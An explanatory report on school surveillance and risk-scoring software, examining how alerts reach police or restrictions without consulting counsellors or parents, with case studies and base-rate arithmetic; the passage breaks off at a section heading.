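# Human consultation and procedural safeguards in automated risk decisions about students

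## What automated risk systems in schools do

An automated risk system in a school is software that flags or scores students as possibly dangerous to others, in danger themselves, or likely to fail or leave school. The largest category monitors what students do online. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) report in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* that American schools have bought more of these services every year since 2013. Early products collected public social media posts from a defined area around a school. Current ones scan students' documents, email, searches and chats. Other risk systems check camera feeds for guns or use grades and attendance to predict which students are likely to fail or leave.

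The software produces alerts, risk scores or both. An alert is a message to staff, a vendor or the police that a student or an event may need action. A risk score is the system's estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely an outcome is for one student. An alert or score may lead to help, a restriction or no action. A restriction is any action that limits a student, from file deletion or an account lock to suspension, arrest or an involuntary hospital examination.

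### Monitoring of accounts and devices

Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon, Securly Aware and Lightspeed Alert are four widely sold American monitoring products. O'Daffer and colleagues describe the basic sequence they share. A district buys the service and gives the company access to students' online activity. The company's software screens that activity continuously and, when it detects a possible problem, sends school administrators an alert with the student's name and the content. The same companies often sell web filters, which block pages, whereas monitoring links what a student wrote or read to that student's identity and reports it to staff.

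Products differ in the data they monitor. Gaggle covers school email, documents, calendars and chats in Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and the learning platform Canvas, along with some web activity. GoGuardian says its Beacon product analyses search queries, browsing (including social media), Gmail and Outlook, popular AI chat sites and other web apps on school-issued devices. A Beacon alert names the student and gives a category, a severity level, a timeline, screenshots and recent browsing history.

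These systems detect risk with keyword lists and machine-learning models, usually together. A keyword list checks whether a listed phrase occurs in the text. A machine-learning model, which learns its rules from past examples, scores how closely new text resembles the examples of risk. Someone then has to choose the threshold, the score that triggers an alert. A low threshold catches more students in trouble but also flags more students who are fine.

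The vendor and the district both help decide what triggers an alert. The vendor builds the model, and the district can adjust how it is used. In Beacon, the district turns risk categories on or off and sets a sensitivity for each. Gaggle will add filters for slang that a district notices among its students. Securly used to rate its confidence in each alert from 1 to 5 and let staff choose the lowest rating they wanted to receive. It now uses "wellness levels", which apply to the student rather than to a single message. Each flagged activity lowers the level, and Securly explains that repeated flags can move a student to High Risk and then to Critical, even if none of them is a sign of imminent danger. The level is therefore a running risk score, and a message that the system misread long ago can still affect it.

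An alert's phase determines who receives it. GoGuardian's *Alert Phases* lists five for Beacon: Active Planning, Suicide Ideation, Self Harm, Help & Support (a student looking for a hotline, perhaps for a friend) and Suicide Research (a student looking up statistics, perhaps for an assignment). Only Active Planning alerts can go to the company's round-the-clock reviewers, and only in districts that have that service. Alerts in the other phases go by email to staff the school has listed. If nobody acts within a set interval, the next person on the list gets the message, according to GoGuardian's *Respond to Email Alerts*. The company advises districts to list people trained in the school's suicide prevention plan and generally to leave off teachers and IT administrators who lack mental health training. Its reviewers phone the listed staff and never the parents, according to GoGuardian's *Escalation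 Lists*. The public broadcaster WHYY reported that alerts in Pennsylvania's Central Bucks district can sometimes reach parents and police too.

Gaggle's own employees review flagged items before the company contacts the school. According to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, one reviewer reads the item with the text around it and either discards it or passes it to a colleague, who grades its urgency. Gaggle emails less urgent concerns to the district's emergency contacts, who may be a superintendent, a principal or a counsellor. If the threat is immediate, the reviewer telephones them. If three attempts fail and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the police for a wellness check, in which officers visit to see whether the child is safe. Lightspeed's specialists follow a similar order, working down a list that the district edits. Law enforcement is last on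 that list, according to Lightspeed Systems' *Will the safety specialists call for every alert*.

Gaggle calls such police contact very rare. It judges about 0.0036% of the items it analyses serious enough to tell an adult about, and about 0.41% of those incidents lead to a request for a wellness check. But it reports analysing about 10 billion items in a school year. If these figures cover the same period, they imply roughly 360,000 incidents and nearly 1,500 requests to the police.

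Local rules determine how a district handles the message once it arrives. In the school district BPS101, the *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure* leaves low and medium alerts on a dashboard and doesn't require staff to act on them. Principals are the first to review every high alert, and they consult Student Services if they think it appropriate. A counsellor may therefore never see a message about self-harm.

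### What 14 monitoring companies offer

These products are fairly typical of the industry, as far as anyone has measured it. O'Daffer and colleagues searched the publisher EdSurge's index of education technology and GovSpend, a database of American public purchasing records, and found 169 candidate companies. They kept the 14 that sold to schools, monitored students' online activity and tied alerts to named individuals. They collected the companies' website material between February and June 2024. Two coders then independently labelled each site against a list of 40 features and discussed disagreements until they fully agreed.

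| What the company's website describes | Companies (of 14) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring around the clock, outside school as well as in it | 12 | 86% |
| Flagging by artificial intelligence | 10 | 71% |
| Company staff on call after hours | 10 | 71% |
| A human team that reviews automated alerts | 6 | 43% |
| A platform where parents can see their child's alerts | 6 | 43% |
| Individual "wellness" or "risk" scores | 4 | 29% |
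| Contacting the police itself | 2 | 14% |

O'Daffer and colleagues point out that a company's website is a sales document, and the contract may differ from what it describes. Sergeant Laboratories published almost nothing and declined to answer questions, so its entry is blank in most rows.

Several of the counts also look low compared with the companies' own material. The coders recorded no human review team at Gaggle or Securly. Yet Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises human review of every alert, and Securly sells an add-on in which its On-Call team verifies cases and notifies the school's contacts of extreme risks. The police row includes only Gaggle and Netsweeper, but Lightspeed Systems also contacts local law enforcement when a threat is imminent and no school contact answers. The study listed GoGuardian's automated method as unspecified, but the company now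 describes Beacon's detection as AI. Some of these differences may reflect changes since 2024. Even so, human reviewers and direct police contact are probably more common than the table suggests, and a district cannot rely on industry averages to learn how its own vendor handles overnight alerts.

### Early warning scores

Early warning systems use attendance, grades and disciplinary records that the school already keeps to produce a list of students whom the system rates as likely to drop out, fail or get into trouble. The simplest systems apply a fixed rule, such as flagging anyone who has missed a tenth of school days or failed a core subject. Others use a statistical model, fitted to the records of earlier students, to estimate each current student's probability of such an outcome. The district, the state or the vendor chooses the cut-off for flagging a student. The list normally goes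 to counsellors, principals or a support team, who might offer tutoring or arrange a meeting.

*AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes a Florida district that shared grades and attendance, which are ordinary dropout indicators, with the local police department to generate a list of "potential future criminals". Because the list went to the police, students on it were likely to get attention from officers rather than a tutor. The school board ended the data sharing after a coalition of 30 organisations campaigned against it.

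### Cameras that look for weapons

Gun-detection software analyses video images, often from cameras that the school already has. An image-recognition model compares shapes in each frame with those it learned from pictures of guns, and assigns a confidence value to any likely match. If the value is above a cut-off, which the vendor usually sets, the software sends the image to a reviewer, school security staff or both. The alert concerns an event and may not include a student's name or history. Its recipients expect to act within seconds, so they seldom include a counsellor. In Baltimore in 2025, when software flagged a student's bag of chips as a possible weapon, a school resource officer (a police officer stationed in a school) reviewed the alert and the principal called the police.

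### Software for threat assessment

In a threat assessment, a team from several professions follows a structured process to judge whether a student who made a threat means to carry it out and what help is needed. The software mostly assists people who are already looking at a particular student. It stores interview notes, teachers' observations and records of earlier incidents, guides the team through the assessment questions and may propose a level of concern. The assessment's designers usually define these levels, and the result stays with the team, which can reach a different conclusion.

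Monitoring products have begun to organize the activity they flag into cases. In Securly's flow chart, flagged activity opens a new case or joins an existing one, and teachers can add what they have noticed through a separate tool. WARNS, a student assessment from Washington State University, scores six areas of a student's life and gives an overall result of low, moderate or high. The university has renamed this result from "Total Risk" to "Total Need for Support". It is meant to inform a conversation with the student about where they may need support.

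### How many schools use them, and why

The fullest recent figures come from *Hand in Hand*, published in October 2025 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. *Hand in Hand* surveyed national samples of 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, 1,018 parents of students in those grades, and 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 about the 2024–25 school year. In the survey, 89% of teachers and 87% of students reported that their schools monitor student activity. The teachers' figure has barely changed since 2021–22. Among teachers whose schools monitor, 29% said that monitoring extends to students' personal devices and 39% said that it continues outside school hours. Both shares are well below what the companies' round-the-clock services would allow, though teachers may not know every setting.

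The same survey covers the other systems less precisely. In it, 61% of teachers said their school uses data to predict outcomes such as dropping out or readiness for college, and 20% said it predicts which students are likely to commit a crime or an act of violence. Weapons detection was reported by 36%, but that question covered entrance scanners as well as cameras.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates over free speech, gives a lower estimate, citing a *New York Times* report that nearly half of American students from kindergarten to grade 12 are subject to digital surveillance. The two numbers can both be right, because the survey leaves out younger children and defines monitoring broadly enough to include a teacher viewing students' screens during a lesson. Cai (2026), in *Beyond the Classroom*, reports that Gaggle alone covers more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500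 districts. Senso, in Britain, claims in *Safeguarding, Classroom Management and IT Tools for Schools* that more than 12,000 schools across 30 countries use its platform, but that platform also includes filtering and classroom control.

Schools have serious reasons to buy these systems. Youth suicide has risen, school shootings recur, and many schools have too few counsellors to notice every student in distress. Some students write things they will not tell an adult. A staff member quoted in Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024) was glad that GoGuardian had flagged cases where the school could intervene. Others value coverage outside working hours. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) quoted the director of emergency management at Denver Public Schools, who was grateful for calls at two on a Saturday morning. Students' own fears are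 another reason. Ray and Boitey cite a survey in which only 37% of Black and 40% of Hispanic secondary students agreed that they were safe from violence at school, compared with 53% of white students.

Federal law and government grants both encourage schools to monitor students online. Lightspeed's chief of staff told *Teen Vogue* that the Children's Internet Protection Act requires monitoring on district devices. Cai agrees that the Act requires schools with federal funding to monitor minors' online activity and block obscene content, but argues that Congress meant it to restrict access to harmful material, not to justify constant surveillance of behaviour. Six of the 14 companies in the 2025 study explained on their websites how to apply for government grants to pay for the service. Vendors also claim large benefits. GoGuardian estimates that Beacon has kept 18,623 students from physical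 harm since March 2020, but no independent research has confirmed this figure.

### From alert to restriction

The mildest restrictions can take effect before any staff member has reviewed the content. Securly's software quarantines content that matches set rules, and Gaggle's removes explicit material from district servers. A person must decide on heavier measures, such as locking an account, searching a bag, removing a student from class or suspending them. Arrest and involuntary hospital examination, in which clinicians assess someone without their consent, are more severe still. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked about consequences ranging from trouble at school to contact by police or immigration officers, and found that they remained common in 2024–25 but had not increased from the year before. Once officers arrive after a referral to the police, the school no longer controls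 what happens to the student.

Several people may know something that the alert leaves out. A counsellor (here including school psychologists and social workers) may already be working with the student. The American certification board NBCC (2025) urges counsellors to learn how monitoring tools work and how often they may raise false alarms. In England, the safeguarding lead, the senior staff member responsible for child protection, holds the record of earlier concerns. A threat assessment team can compare one sentence with the student's wider pattern of behaviour. Parents know what has happened at home, and the student knows why they wrote the words.

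A vendor's reviewer lacks background on the student. Gaggle says that its algorithm reviews content anonymously, without that background. Its reviewers can still usefully dismiss obvious mistakes, but full human review means examination by a person with the information, time and authority to reject the alert.

Schools can notify parents, students and counsellors or consult them, and the two are easy to confuse. Notification means telling them what the school has done or will do. Consultation means asking for their information and views while the decision can still change. Suppose a monitoring system flags a violent short story. If the principal suspends the student and rings the parents that afternoon, the parents have only been notified. To consult them, the principal would have to ring before deciding, ask what they know about the story and be prepared to drop the matter. Similarly, a counsellor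 copied into an alert email knows about the case but has no part in the decision until someone asks for their judgement and waits for the answer.

An emergency exception lets staff act first when serious harm is imminent and requires them to consult soon afterwards. In other cases, schools can choose whether to consult before acting, but most of the product features described above, such as escalation lists, repeated emails and parent platforms, support notification rather than consultation. Many families are unprepared even for notification. Only half of the parents in the 2025 survey said that their child's school monitors student activity, while a quarter said that it does not and another quarter were unsure. Some of these parents will first learn that the software exists from a call about something their child wrote.

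## How an alert becomes a restriction without consultation

An alert usually passes through five stages before it leads to a restriction on a student. At detection, software matches a student's words, pictures or movements to a category of risk. At vendor review, someone working for the company checks the match and discards it or sends it on. The reviewer or the software then labels its severity. Routing delivers the alert to particular people, whose response is the final stage. Some products skip vendor review or combine it with labelling, but the order is otherwise similar.

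Counsellors and parents can be left out at every stage, often without anyone deciding to exclude them. Much of what the public knows about individual cases comes from families who sued, since school districts seldom discuss a student or a pending lawsuit. Officials have confirmed parts of some accounts, in Baltimore County almost minute by minute, but other parts remain allegations.

### Detection: deleted photographs in Lawrence

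Software can restrict a student before anyone has seen the alert. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a case in Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district used Gaggle. The software flagged some of a photography class's photos as nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' Google Drives. The students then had to go to the principal's office, where those with backups on their own devices used them to show that it was a false alarm.

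The software removed the photographs before anyone asked the students for an explanation, which the photographs themselves would have provided. Unless Gaggle or the district had kept copies, a student without a backup could only describe the picture and hope that the principal believed them. The accusation can be serious. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) mentions two Lawrence students who were accused of uploading child pornography. Schools have reason to take real sexual images of minors off their servers quickly, but an art teacher who could still open the files might have cleared the class in a few minutes.

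District officials later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts. This should make wrongful deletions rarer, but it doesn't help students whose files the software still deletes by mistake.

Detection also limits what everyone later in the process sees. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated from Lawrence High School in 2024, told Lurye that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Gaggle's browser tool can also capture drafts and unsent text, according to company material that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a civil liberties group, quoted in a court brief. Such an alert may contain words that the student had already decided against, and it omits the conversation's tone and anything people in the room said aloud.

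### Vendor review, severity labels and alerts at night

Vendor review may restore some of this context, depending on the product and the contract. The Marana school district in Arizona uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation points out that only Gaggle, of the three, includes human review as standard. A principal in such a district may receive some alerts that a person has read and others that come straight from the software. Gaggle calls its reviewers trained safety professionals, but the students suing the Lawrence district allege that the company outsources the work to contractors.

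Even a careful reviewer has little information about the student's situation. In the Marana case, described below, the reviewer would have seen a screenshot in which a student threatened to shoot up his school, but it could not have shown that his mother was beside him and had already told him off. Forwarding the alert was reasonable. However, a principal may assume that the company has checked whether the threat is credible, when its reviewer could only check whether the words looked like a threat.

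How hard Gaggle tries to reach someone depends on the severity label. In KGUN 9's *Marana High School parents sue MUSD after student is suspended*, a Marana spokesperson described the process for messages to the district's tip line, which Gaggle also handles. If Gaggle judges a message to be a major safety concern, it texts and calls staff until one of them takes charge. If nobody answers, Gaggle contacts the local police, as it can with its monitoring alerts.

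At night, this procedure can lead to a police visit because nobody answered the phone. A counsellor who sleeps through the call is not consulted, just like one whom the district never listed. The sequence Gaggle describes also has no step for calling the parents, although late in the evening they are probably in the same house as the student. A district could add them to the list or require its own on-call employee to phone them, but the vendor's default includes neither step.

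Round-the-clock alerts can also bring help that would otherwise come too late. Lawrence officials say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and school board member Anne Costello defended the intrusion on students' privacy as a trade for "the greater good". Amy Bennett, chief of staff at Lightspeed Systems, told Lurye that the software helps understaffed schools notice early signs of bullying, self-harm, violence or abuse before they have to punish anyone. The Lawrence officials gave no case histories, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the students Gaggle flagged there would have found help another way. Still, if a student is writing about suicide at two in the morning and no adult at home can be reached, a police visit may well be better than waiting for the counsellor's office to open.

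### Routing to police: Polk and Pasco counties

In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, Gaggle alerts went to the school safety programme. Programme officers said at public school board meetings that they had received nearly 500 alerts over four years, which had led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under the Baker Act, a Florida law that covers people who pose a risk to themselves or others. If each case came from a separate alert, about one alert in seven led to involuntary hospitalization.

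Gaggle's 0.41% rate of requests for wellness checks covers only the calls the company makes itself, not what the district's officers do after an alert arrives. The Polk figures show that officers there resorted to involuntary examination far more often than that rate would lead a school board to expect.

Some of the students in the 72 cases may have been in immediate danger, and the alert may have saved their lives. The public figures don't show how many were, or whether anyone spoke to a counsellor or a parent first, and the district did not comment to Lurye. But a message about a student's state of mind went to a safety programme with officers, who have the power to start an involuntary examination. Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging. A counsellor who already knew the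 student might have found a less drastic way to keep them safe.

Routing can also leave no time for consultation. At an arts school in West Palm Beach that piloted Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Alexa Manganiotis, a 16-year-old who interviewed the teacher for the school newspaper, told Lurye that someone took the students away about five minutes later. Her account is second-hand, and the two students may have needed a quick response. But five minutes was probably too short to reach their parents, let alone listen to them.

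Some alerts bypass the school. Shahar Pasch, a Florida education lawyer, represented a girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested the girl on school grounds within hours. Rules about how a school handles its own vendor's alerts would not have applied to her case.

In Pasco County, Florida, police received a list of students, none of whom had made a threat. This appears to be the list of "potential future criminals" that Ray and Boitey describe. The *Tampa Bay Times* reported in 2020 that the sheriff's office had built it by combining school records of grades, attendance and discipline with child welfare records and its own files. Poor grades or a history of abuse could count against a child. The sheriff's office put about 420 students on the list and did not tell them or their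 parents. It defended the list as a way for deputies in schools to offer mentoring and support.

The failure in Pasco differs from a badly handled alert because there was no incident for a counsellor or parent to explain. Families could not correct a record or dispute a score they had never heard of. Using child welfare records was especially troubling because a child who tells an adult about abuse is normally seeking protection, and here the resulting record could make the child look more like a future offender.

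In December 2024, the sheriff's office settled a federal lawsuit over a companion programme in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people they considered likely to offend, including some teenagers. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, had brought the suit on behalf of residents. The office admitted violating the plaintiffs' constitutional rights and agreed to pay $105,000. The settlement is strong evidence against the home visits, but it did not resolve whether the list of students was lawful.

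### A response fixed by law: Fairview

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. According to her mother, Lesley Mathis, the friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, though she is not. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and she was arrested before the morning was over. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1167* (2025) identifies the district as Williamson County Schools and lists the exact date of the arrest as unknown.

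Mathis says the authorities interrogated and strip-searched her daughter and kept her in a cell overnight. In a lawsuit against the school system, her parents allege that they couldn't talk to her until the next day. The girl didn't know why they hadn't come, and later told her mother she thought her parents hated her. The court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

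Tennessee had passed a zero-tolerance law that year requiring any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to law enforcement immediately. Such a law makes consultation look like delay, so an administrator may fear that calling a parent or finding a counsellor first would break it. Calling the police at once avoids that criticism.

The law, as Lurye describes it, required a report, not an arrest, and left someone to decide whether the girl's sentence threatened mass violence against a school. The sentence named no school, and the messages just before it would have helped a reader judge what she meant. A counsellor could have read the conversation and spoken to her while an administrator rang her parents. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Fairview tried this, because the district did not respond to Lurye's questions.

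The girl's psychological evaluation came from the court, after her arrest. If someone qualified had assessed her earlier, the police would have had more than one sentence to judge the danger by. Her parents were also excluded mostly while she was in custody, when the school could no longer arrange a call or a visit. The useful time for a school to consult a family is therefore before the referral, or at the same time if the law allows no delay.

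Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school system had not used the product as intended. He said it is meant to find early warning signs so that adults can step in before a problem reaches the police, and he wished the school had treated the message as a "teachable moment". His criticism of the response is fair, and the case also shows how little control a vendor has over an alert once a district receives it, particularly in a state where threats must by law go straight to the police.

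### A mother's account that changed little: Marana

The mother of a Marana High School sophomore got an early phone call, which the Fairview parents apparently did not. Arizona Agenda's *Keyboard crime and punishment* recounts the family's version of events, as set out in their federal lawsuit. Before school on 9 October 2024, her son was at home drafting an email to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed a few jokes on his school-issued laptop and read them aloud to her. In the last one, written in mock gang slang, he said he would "shoot up da skool" unless he got a better grade. She told him to delete it in case he sent it by accident, and he deleted it.

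Gaggle had already captured the student's draft email, and the principal received a screenshot. Within an hour of the student closing his laptop, according to the complaint quoted in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Student types, deletes shooting 'joke' in email in AZ, suit says*, the principal and a school resource officer called his mother, asked where he was and told her about the message. She said that she had been with him, that he was joking and that he had never intended to send it. The principal suspended him for 10 days that same day and pushed for 45.

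His mother's explanation may have helped the school decide that it was not in immediate danger. It did not lock down or evacuate, and the police were not involved beyond the resource officer's part in the first call. The school even let the student onto campus to take a practice college entrance test. But his mother's account seems to have made no difference to the decision about punishment.

The reason may be a decision the school had made weeks earlier. In September 2024, a 14-year-old killed four people at Apalachee High School in Georgia, and a wave of hoax threats followed. The Marana principal wrote to families that jokes about guns and school violence could lead to long-term suspension or expulsion. A firm warning was understandable given the timing. But if a school punishes jokes as well as threats, a parent can't change the outcome by explaining that her son was joking. Although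 the principal asked the mother questions, the school was in effect notifying her rather than consulting her.

The family also alleges that the principal never spoke to the student before suspending him. They say that when he returned to school, nobody asked about his mental health, his access to guns or whether he wanted to carry out the threat. They also allege that a hearing officer questioned him for less than a minute before the district approved the longer suspension, and that they had no chance to cross-examine the principal. If this is true, the school considered the message serious enough for a long suspension but never asked the questions that would have shown whether he was dangerous.

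The district brought in counselling only as a condition of leniency, offering to cut the suspension from 45 days to 11 if the student completed three sessions. After weeks of appeals, it reduced the suspension to nine days, but he had already served 11 and attended two of the sessions. His lawyer, Aaron Baumann, argues that the reduction to nine matters because a suspension of less than 10 days cannot be appealed to the school board.

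The district has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit and has declined to discuss the case while the lawsuit continues. Dunn reported in September 2026 that the case was still before a trial court. No court has yet established what the principal asked, or whether the law allowed the district to punish the student for a draft written at home.

### A dismissed alert: Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, armed police responding to an alert from Omnilert, a gun-detection software, handcuffed students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The district's safety staff had already dismissed the alert. When the district began installing Omnilert, an official said alerts would go to administrators, school resource officers and the county police, according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023).

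The district's formal procedure is more cautious than that list suggests. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety review each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nobody is supposed to take further action if they cancel it. Other administrators receive the alert and any cancellation only for information.

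Accounts of the evening differ about who reviewed the alert and who called the police. The district's update, which it issued jointly with the police department, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's director of school safety, its school safety manager and a Safe Schools facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
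| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Human review had worked, since three people with the authority to reject the alert did so within about two minutes. But the principal reported it 11 minutes later as though it were still active, and by the time officers reached the school, the alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The officers could not have known from that description that the report began with software or that the reviewers had found no gun.

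Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how this happened. It found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image, The Baltimore Banner reported. Investigators thought that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation text. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, who were the right people to consult, but did not wait to hear from them before the police response began. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

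Part of the problem was that the alert went to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the police department, although only a few of them were responsible for deciding whether it was real. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not verify this. Investigators recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages and hold training twice a year.

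An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on a bag of Doritos and other features of the image had made it look like a gun, but the inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general found no sign of bias in the system. The grandfather of Taki Allen, the student holding the bag, still believes that race played a part and doubts that the principal would have reported a group of white students. The finding about the software does not resolve that doubt, which concerns the principal's judgement.

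Allen and three other students sued in November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, they allege that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error before the alert reached the district, and that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. The students say officers then arrived with guns drawn, ordered the four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Allen said he wondered whether he was going to die. Body camera footage confirms the drawn guns and the handcuffs, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026).

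Omnilert apologized to the students but defended its design. It said the software sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome. It also said that everyone who received the alert received the cancellation. This design is reasonable if a cancellation reliably stops the response. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. The district therefore depends on people to dismiss nearly every alert, and on everyone else to follow their decision.

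After the incident, the district said that administrators with concerns would contact its safety or schools director directly, and that the police would remind resource officers of the after-hours procedure. It retrained administrators and police partners in November. County councilman Julian Jones, who had requested a review, said the agencies had also shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, though the joint update gives no details of them. On 7 November 2025, police searched another county school, Parkville High, in a second incident that the AI Incident Database links to Omnilert. Staff moved students to a supervised area, and officers found no weapon.

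The students are asking the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee also want police dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and to tell responding officers when a call began with an AI alert.

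## What a risk score can justify

Software that searches for something rare will raise mostly false alerts even if it tells danger from safety fairly well, so a system like Omnilert, whose alerts staff nearly always dismiss, isn't necessarily faulty. What a school may reasonably do to a student because of an alert depends first on how likely the alert is to be correct.

### How often an alert is correct

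Sensitivity is the share of students in danger whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of students not in danger whom it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all students who are in danger, whether or not anyone knows about them. Together they determine the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be correct:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

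In a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, 50 are in danger, a base rate of 0.5%. The district's software has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50. Its specificity is 97%, so it also flags 3% of the other 9,950 students, or about 299. Of the roughly 339 alerts, 40 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 12%. A principal who knows only that the software flagged a student should assume that the student is probably not in danger.

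Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge software that predicts rare dangers. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this software is right about 97% of students, even though software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.5%.

Suppose a counsellor checks every alert before anyone acts on it, keeps 90% of the correct ones and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 66 alerts remain, 36 of them correct, and the positive predictive value rises to 55%. But the counsellor also rejects correct alerts about four students who are in danger.

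The gain shrinks if the counsellor defers to the score. The last row of the table shows the case where the counsellor passes on a random half of the alerts only because the software raised them.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Positive predictive value | Students in danger missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 339 | 40 | 299 | 12% | 10 |
| Counsellor checks every alert | 66 | 36 | 30 | 55% | 14 |
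| Counsellor checks only half | 202 | 38 | 164 | 19% | 12 |

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the software. The same product would be right in 58% of its alerts if 500 of the 10,000 students were in danger, but in only about 1% if five were. Its alerts therefore deserve more trust in a clinic for teenagers who have recently harmed themselves than in a whole school, and very little when the product is used to look for a student planning a shooting. A district also can't rely on a positive predictive value measured in another district where the danger is more common.

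### What the alert counts from Lawrence measure

Few real figures exist to compare with the invented ones. Companies don't disclose their false-alert rates, Lurye found, so the public learns them only if a school keeps its own records. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, kept such records. Gaggle sent it more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

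Officials therefore thought a little over a third of the alerts raised a real concern, about three times the share in the invented district. But the two figures measure different things. Gaggle's reviewers had already discarded some items before the district saw them. The district also bought the service to detect bullying as well as self-harm and threats of violence, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025), and bullying is far more common than mortal danger. Finally, the count records what officials decided, and they may have dismissed an alert about a student who was in trouble but denied it.

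The Lawrence count does not measure missed cases. Suppose that 400 of the alerts were correct. If the software had missed 100 other students in trouble, its sensitivity would be 80%. If it had missed 1,200, its sensitivity would be 25%, but the district's log of alerts would be the same. To find out which was true, someone would have to identify the students who were in danger but never triggered an alert, perhaps through hospital records, anonymous surveys or what students later told counsellors. A 2024 essay in Time pointed out that no study had done this for school monitoring software, or had followed up flagged students to see whether they were at risk.

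A correct alert may also add less than it seems to. The students suing the Lawrence district allege that Gaggle often seizes students' messages asking for help before they reach the teacher, counsellor or parent. If so, some of the alerts that officials counted as successes concerned students who were already trying to tell an adult.

Supporters point to outcomes instead. *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, published in The Pitch, reports that the school district in Neosho, Missouri, averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon, and that the number then fell to zero. The company credits its product and claims that youth suicide rates are 26% lower in counties that use it. The software may have contributed to Neosho's improvement, but with an average of two deaths a year, chance alone would produce a year without any about one time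 in seven. A longer run of such years would be harder to attribute to chance, but a district that has lost several students usually tries more than one remedy. Counties that buy monitoring software may also differ from other counties in wealth or in access to mental health care.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

The best evidence on whether a risk score helps students comes from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state's Department of Public Instruction launched in 2012 and no longer runs. Each year the system gave middle school students across the state a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating from high school on time, and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Its models used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, race and family income. School counsellors, the main users, consulted the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

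*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. The labels did sort students by risk. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. Given one random student who graduated on time and one who did not, the system ranked the second as higher risk about 80% of the time.

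Only a little over 30% of students labeled high-risk failed to graduate on time. This positive predictive value was low even though the base rate was about 10%, far higher than the rate of any danger to life. Some of the other labeled students may have graduated on time because their schools helped them, making correct predictions look like errors, but probably not many, given how small the measured effect of that help was.

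Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores also consistently understated students' chances of graduating, by different amounts for different groups. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explained that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students who had graduated on time 60% of the time. But among students who in fact graduated 80% of the time, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students around 60. A counsellor who read a score of 35 as a 35% chance of graduating would have thought that a student with an 80% chance would probably not graduate.

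#### Errors that fall on different groups

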